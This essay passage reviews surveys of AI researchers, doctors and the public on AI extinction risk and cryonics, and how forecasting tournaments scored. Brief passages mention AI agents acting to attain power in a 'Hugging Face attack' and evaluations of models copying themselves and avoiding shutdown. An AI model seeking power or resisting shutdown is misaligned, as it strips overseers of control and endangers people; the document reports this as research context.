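AI Impacts has repeated much the same survey since 2016. It writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, so most of them have no special interest in the far future. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare three rounds of the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

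| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its effects are extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance that they are extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2016, the typical researcher gave about a 1 in 20 chance to something like extinction. Andrew Ng had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars the year before, but he was talking about when to start work, which is compatible with that estimate. In the 2023 survey, 54 percent of researchers said Stuart Russell's version of the problem, that a machine does exactly what you ask for and not what you want, was very important or among the most important in the field. But researchers generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than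 other problems in AI. A researcher who held both views could stay silent for years without rejecting the argument.

Etzioni's 2016 poll asked only about dates, so it could not have shown this. Researchers also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Of those who thought in 2023 that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

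The percentages are rough. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 as the year by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every task, but those whom AI Impacts asked about every occupation gave 2116, almost 70 years later, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Estimates of small probabilities may be even less reliable. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of the risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave answers that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, but few of them can have had a well-considered reason for answering 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

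Other surveys found lower estimates of the risk or asked about it in different words. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2060, much as in 2016. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022, 36 percent of researchers who study language and computing agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, while 64 percent rejected the claim, or at least that wording of it. Together, these surveys suggest that the field was divided, with either a large minority or a small majority taking the danger seriously.

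The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports a survey from 2024. Its title sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates have kept moving closer. Even these answers are old for such a fast-moving subject. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The only trait for which researchers' median estimate was below 50% was "take actions to attain power". OpenAI's agents did something close to this in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

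### The researchers who don't reply

In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its survey didn't take part. This biases the results only if researchers' views, or something correlated with those views, affected whether they replied.

Suppose that worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as everyone else, and that a share s of the replies come from worried people. The true share in the whole field is then

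s / (s + k(1 − s)).

In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If experts who held this view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be about 23 percent. If they were half as likely, it would be about 55 percent. A survey with a low response rate can therefore understate concern as easily as overstate it. A larger sample doesn't help, because the ratio between the two groups' response rates stays the same however many people reply.

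Critics mostly suspect that researchers who are concerned about AI were more likely to respond. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned may never have opened the survey. Scientific American ran an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this bias. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid each respondent $50, which should attract people who have no strong opinion. About 95 percent of those who answered the first question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

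Grace adds a more telling check in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or something similarly bad. People that uninterested are unlikely to have joined to spread alarm, so activists didn't produce the result. But the check can't account for sceptics who refused to answer. Someone like Dreyfus, who had thought about AI for decades and considered such surveys worthless, is missing from both the full sample and the uninterested part of it. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, but doubts there are many.

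Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. The survey therefore underrepresents company staff and well-known researchers, the people reporters were most likely to call, although seniority made little difference to the answers. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median chance of extinction, 10 percent compared with 5 percent for those from Europe and North America, so the missing replies from Asia probably made the field look slightly less worried than it was.

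### Concern without familiarity

A researcher who calls a danger real may never have studied the argument for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 people with experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is an easy statement to accept, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

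Field had begun the survey by asking how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (doing what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
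| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

In Field's survey, 21 percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract states that only 21 percent had heard of it, but some of the other respondents knew a little about it.

The table shows that many experts hadn't read the literature on AI risk, but it overstates the gap. More than 40 percent also lacked any real knowledge of two technical terms from their own field. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and while 63 percent were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what Omohundro argued.

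The respondents' opinions tended to form two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that humans could always turn it off, and that the risks were overstated. They also tended to want advanced AI sooner. People in the second expected AI to develop self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned. The clusters come from correlations between answers, many of them modest, and most respondents did not hold a pure version of either view.

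Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. There is some support for this, since 15 percent of people who knew about scalable oversight thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the off-switch argument was only 0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in opinion. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. It is also unclear whether familiarity changes opinion or the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger.

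Field's respondents also each read one of four short passages, among them an excerpt from Russell, part of Bill Joy's essay and, as a control, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed respondents' opinions. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's excerpt would probably have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

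The sample is small and uneven. Field wrote to 1,090 people, and about 10 percent (111) replied. Most had published at a large machine learning conference, but some were doctoral students or Field's professional contacts. Only 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the survey. Most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the fellowship where Field was working. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so those ten could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern.

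### Brain preservation

Michael Hendricks and Kenneth Hayworth disagreed in 2015 about whether memories leave traces that preservation can capture. In 2024, 312 neuroscientists answered a survey on related questions. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, in *What are memories made of?* (2025), report that 33 of them had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had submitted work to a general neuroscience conference. The response rate was 12 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second.

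The researchers asked neuroscientists about a brain successfully preserved with the chemical method Hayworth favoured. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that at least some long-term memories could in theory be read from it. On a separate question, the median was a 40 percent chance that the preserved brain could in theory be used to build a computer emulation with the original brain's memories and behaviour. The median rose to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded the living brain's activity beforehand.

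Answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the 41 percent average doesn't represent a widely held opinion, and Hendricks and Hayworth each had substantial support. Most of the neuroscientists also thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and positions of individual molecules, which was roughly Hendricks's point about receptors.

The same team surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), using a website for medical professionals that paid them $28 or $43 each. The doctors considered a hypothetical elderly patient, preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies then showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses, including the distribution of key molecules. The median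 estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality survived that revival "may be technologically possible", even in the distant future.

The 25 percent figure concerns only whether the information would survive. Revival would also require somebody to invent the technology and use it. The scenario also assumes most of what critics of cryonics dispute. Cryobiologists objected that freezing does severe damage, but in the scenario biopsies have already ruled that out. In practice, teams can't legally start until a doctor has declared death, and the delay harms the brain. When asked, without any ideal scenario, whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 47 percent of doctors called it implausible and 28 percent called it plausible.

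Emil Kendziorra and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who worked on the survey, have a stake in its results. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that people should abolish death. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston says he was hoping for results like these. He published the questions and raw data, and asked sceptics to repeat the study. He also admits that optimistic doctors may have been more likely to respond. The invitation named the subject in its title, which AI Impacts had taken care not to do.

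Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all experts privately regard preservation as absurd. A quarter is far above the "infinitesimally low" odds that David Pegg suggested in 1982, though Pegg was judging the crude freezing methods of the time. Neither survey sampled cryobiologists, so their current opinion is unknown.

There is no well-known survey of chemists about molecular assemblers, and there may be none at all. Richard Jones reported that many critics thought Drexler's proposals too obviously flawed to be worth answering, but nobody seems to have counted how many chemists agreed or how many had no opinion.

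### What experts think their colleagues think

The AI surveys give fairly good evidence that researchers were less dismissive in private than some of their best-known colleagues were in public, which is one sign of pluralistic ignorance. In 2016, the typical researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent. The following year, Brooks wrote that a hostile or misaligned AI was not going to happen.

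There is much less evidence that researchers overestimated how dismissive their colleagues were. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Forty-four percent said not much, 46 percent a moderate amount and 10 percent a lot. But the question was only about dates, and respondents weren't asked whether they thought the typical researcher expected it sooner or later than they did. AI Impacts also asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent said to a large extent or almost entirely. More than half of the survey's respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so some apparently shared a worry that they attributed to misunderstanding in other people. That is what one would expect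 under pluralistic ignorance, but "people" may have meant the general public rather than other researchers.

A simpler explanation for much of the silence is that most researchers had no settled opinion to hide. Even in late 2023, after a year of headlines about AI and extinction, only about 10 percent of those surveyed said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Someone who first estimates the probability of a danger when answering a survey hasn't been holding back a dissenting view for years.

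A reader of Zeleznikow-Johnston's article suspected that many doctors believe nearly all their colleagues would oppose helping patients who want preservation, and that these doctors would speak up if they saw the real figures. In the survey, 58 percent of doctors agreed that helping such a patient could be compassionate care, and 20 percent disagreed. The survey had no question about what doctors expected other doctors to say, so the reader's suspicion is still only a guess.

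## Public opinion and forecasts

If expert silence harmed the public's judgement, people's confidence in their forecasts about AI should have poorly matched what happened. Checking this requires scoring probabilities against outcomes, which is possible for only some forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared error over n forecasts:

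B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n,

where p is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 70 percent chance has seven squared errors of 0.09 and three of 0.49, for an average score of 0.21. A forecaster who gave each a 90 percent chance scores 0.25, the same as someone who gave each 50 percent. The extra 0.04 is the penalty for overconfidence, and it equals the square of the gap between 90 and 70 percent. The 70 percent forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does not score 0, as someone who knew which seven events would happen would.

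Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction against outcomes. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, forecasts of 3 percent and 0.4 percent will both look right. Even if we could watch 100 separate worlds and all of them survived, that wouldn't rule out the higher forecast, because with a 3 percent risk in each, all 100 would survive about one time in 20.

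The remaining evidence consists of forecasts that give dates for AI progress, such as when a program will pass a certain mathematics test, and comparisons of public and specialist estimates from the same years. Both are indirect, since a person who predicts test scores well may still be bad at predicting catastrophes.

### Polls from 2015 to 2020

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports the most detailed early poll, a survey of 2,000 Americans in June 2018. The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had seen a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2061. Part of the gap arises because the researchers' survey defined human-level machines more strictly.

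Zhang and Dafoe also asked what such machines would do to humanity in the long run. Twenty-six percent expected good and 34 percent expected harm, including 12 percent who expected an extremely bad result, possibly extinction. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44 percent of Americans said they worried that AI might one day threaten the existence of the human race. In a 2016 poll for the British Science Association, 36 percent of people in Britain considered AI a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

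The 12 percent is a share of people, while the researchers' median estimate of a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome is a probability, so comparing them doesn't show that the public was more than twice as worried. If every American had agreed with the researchers' estimate, nobody would have picked "extremely bad" as the expected result, but everybody could still have told Monmouth that they were worried.

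In the polls, a third or more of people called AI a threat. This makes it hard to believe one version of the charge, that most people took the experts' silence to mean there was nothing to fear. Those who saw a threat may have got the idea from films, since few of them can have read Omohundro or Bostrom.

The public expected the machines Zhang and Dafoe described much sooner than researchers did. By 2023, the researchers' forecast had moved up to 2047, and AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so the public's expectation looks less gullible than it would have in 2018. Nobody can yet say whether these machines will exist by 2028, but if they arrive near that date, the researchers will have been further off than the public.

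### Newer polls

When Monmouth repeated its question in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the share of worried Americans had risen to 55 percent. For a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center asked the public and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. That question covers jobs and much else besides catastrophe, but the result makes it unlikely that experts have made the public complacent.

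Estimates of extinction risk are closer together. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, compared forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute had collected in 2022. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 percent. Mandel contrasted this with nuclear disasters, which the public has tended to fear more than experts do. The agreement may be partly due to the question's wording, since graduates' answers fell so far in the experiment with example odds.

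The public now expects at least one AI milestone later than experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the institute's results on when AI will forecast better than the best people. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-range questions, expected AI to surpass them by 2028.

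### The public on cryonics

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 249 Swiss adults in spring 2025. About 53 percent had heard of the practice. From a list of statements, 15.7 percent chose one that gave it a good chance of eventually working. Among American doctors that year, 28 percent called some form of revival plausible. The questions differ, but these results don't suggest that the public is more credulous than doctors.

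The researchers include staff of a cryopreservation company and of a foundation that promotes the practice. Their survey opened with a favourable description, which called cryopreservation an experimental practice of emergency medicine and said that a well-preserved brain might hold enough information to restore memories. Respondents therefore read something close to an advocate's message with no opposing view, but few agreed that cryopreservation would work.

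Twenty percent said they were interested or had already signed up, about the same as in earlier American and German surveys. But expressing interest takes little effort, and only about 3,100 Americans, or roughly one in 100,000, have made arrangements.

The charge fits better with the finding that people who had looked for information about cryopreservation were more likely to believe it would work (a correlation of 0.32) and to be open to it themselves. Crowley's search in 2010 had found plenty of advocacy and almost no serious criticism, so reading more could well have made people more favourable. But people who already like the idea also have more reason to look it up, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Respondents knew little about the subject in any case, and only 10 percent knew why companies use vitrification.

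The public's lack of knowledge about nanotechnology seems to have mattered more than its opinions. In a 2004 American survey by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, more than 80 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the field, and few of them could have drawn any conclusion from chemists' silence about assemblers.

### Four months of paid argument

Critics who blame experts for staying silent imply that the two sides of the AI dispute would have moved closer if they had talked properly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that came close to testing this. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another.

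Participants made their first forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and later worked in mixed teams that wrote up the main arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, for distant questions it rewarded people who most accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, and it gave prizes for good explanations.

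Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the institute, that by the end the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had substantially changed the other's views.

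The teams also still gave some old reasons for doubting the danger. One listed in Hadshar's summary is that AI systems won't have ill intent, but Omohundro had explained 15 years earlier why they could be dangerous without it. Other objections were harder to answer, such as the difficulty of killing millions of people who live in remote places. However, when the institute asked the two groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the different dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

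Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were, whereas pluralistic ignorance would lead them to underestimate it.

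The tournament had weaknesses as a test of engagement. In the comments on the announcement, one reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Another noted that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. Participants also complained in the comments that the written exchanges were slow and mostly with anonymous users. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the question had faded from memory.

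### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11, the "concerned" participants, were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to one another and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

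During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubted that more time would have helped, saying in an interview that there was no evidence people would have agreed after 1,000 hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

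The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they thought a yes had only about a 1 percent chance, so they expected the answer to change their estimate by about 0.009 percentage points on average. One of the top cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

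Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

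The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. One reader of the results argued that if a long argument doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Their reaction is fair evidence about the argument's quality, but only if their forecasting skill carries over to AI.

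The collaboration is the best available evidence against the view that engagement would have brought agreement, but it doesn't rule out a weaker benefit. Its participants had settled opinions, whereas undecided listeners in the vaccine experiments shifted their views within minutes. Engagement can also clarify a dispute without ending it, and here it showed that much of the disagreement was about dates. Scholars in other fields report similar results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

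Events may change people's opinions more than arguments do. Mandel followed a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, as judged by a two-hour test. The median answer rose from 60 percent in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 92 percent in July 2023. Some of the rise may have come from new people joining, but it is far larger than any change the institute's debates produced. It would be useful to ask the 22 participants again now, after the Hugging Face attack.

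### How the forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Four of them are about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of a system's abilities. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
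|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the experts' forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four related surprises are a harsh test, though, and neither group was hopeless in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

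An educated sample of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put it at about the third percentile. But the individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

The institute found no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term dangers. The superforecasters' poor predictions about AI benchmarks are therefore a reason to trust their estimate of 0.38 percent less, but not evidence for the experts' estimate of 3 percent.

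Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

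The experts' worst forecast was also in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

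Forecasters got some things right. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to one survey about 2025 were mostly close, though too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Respondents probably follow AI closely, which may be why they did better than the panels Todd reviewed.

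### Whether silence caused the errors

The public was more wrong about AI progress than the experts, but this does not show that the experts' silence was to blame, partly because the experts were wrong in the same direction. If the superforecasters had copied the experts' figures on the four AI benchmarks, their Brier score would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.58, which removes less than a third of the error. Even if the public had heard and believed every expert, it would still have been badly surprised. Open debate might have improved the experts' own estimates, but after four months of it in the tournament, they still gave the Olympiad result a chance of less than one in ten.

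The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The public made errors on those subjects too, although experts have spoken publicly about them. An educated person who knows little about forecasting will probably do badly on all the questions.

The dates don't fit the charge well either. Experts are accused of staying silent before about 2014, but nearly all the scored forecasts come from 2022 or later, when AI researchers were in the news constantly. By then people could hear predictions from Hinton, LeCun and the heads of the AI companies, and they still underestimated AI progress. Nobody seems to have collected dated, numerical forecasts from the public in 2005 that researchers could score today.

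A fairer test would compare equally hard questions on topics that experts had discussed to different extents, or give the experts' written arguments to some forecasters but not others. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance after months of access to experts who gave it 8.6 percent. Because the tournament had no group that worked without the experts, it can't show what the superforecasters would have predicted without that access.
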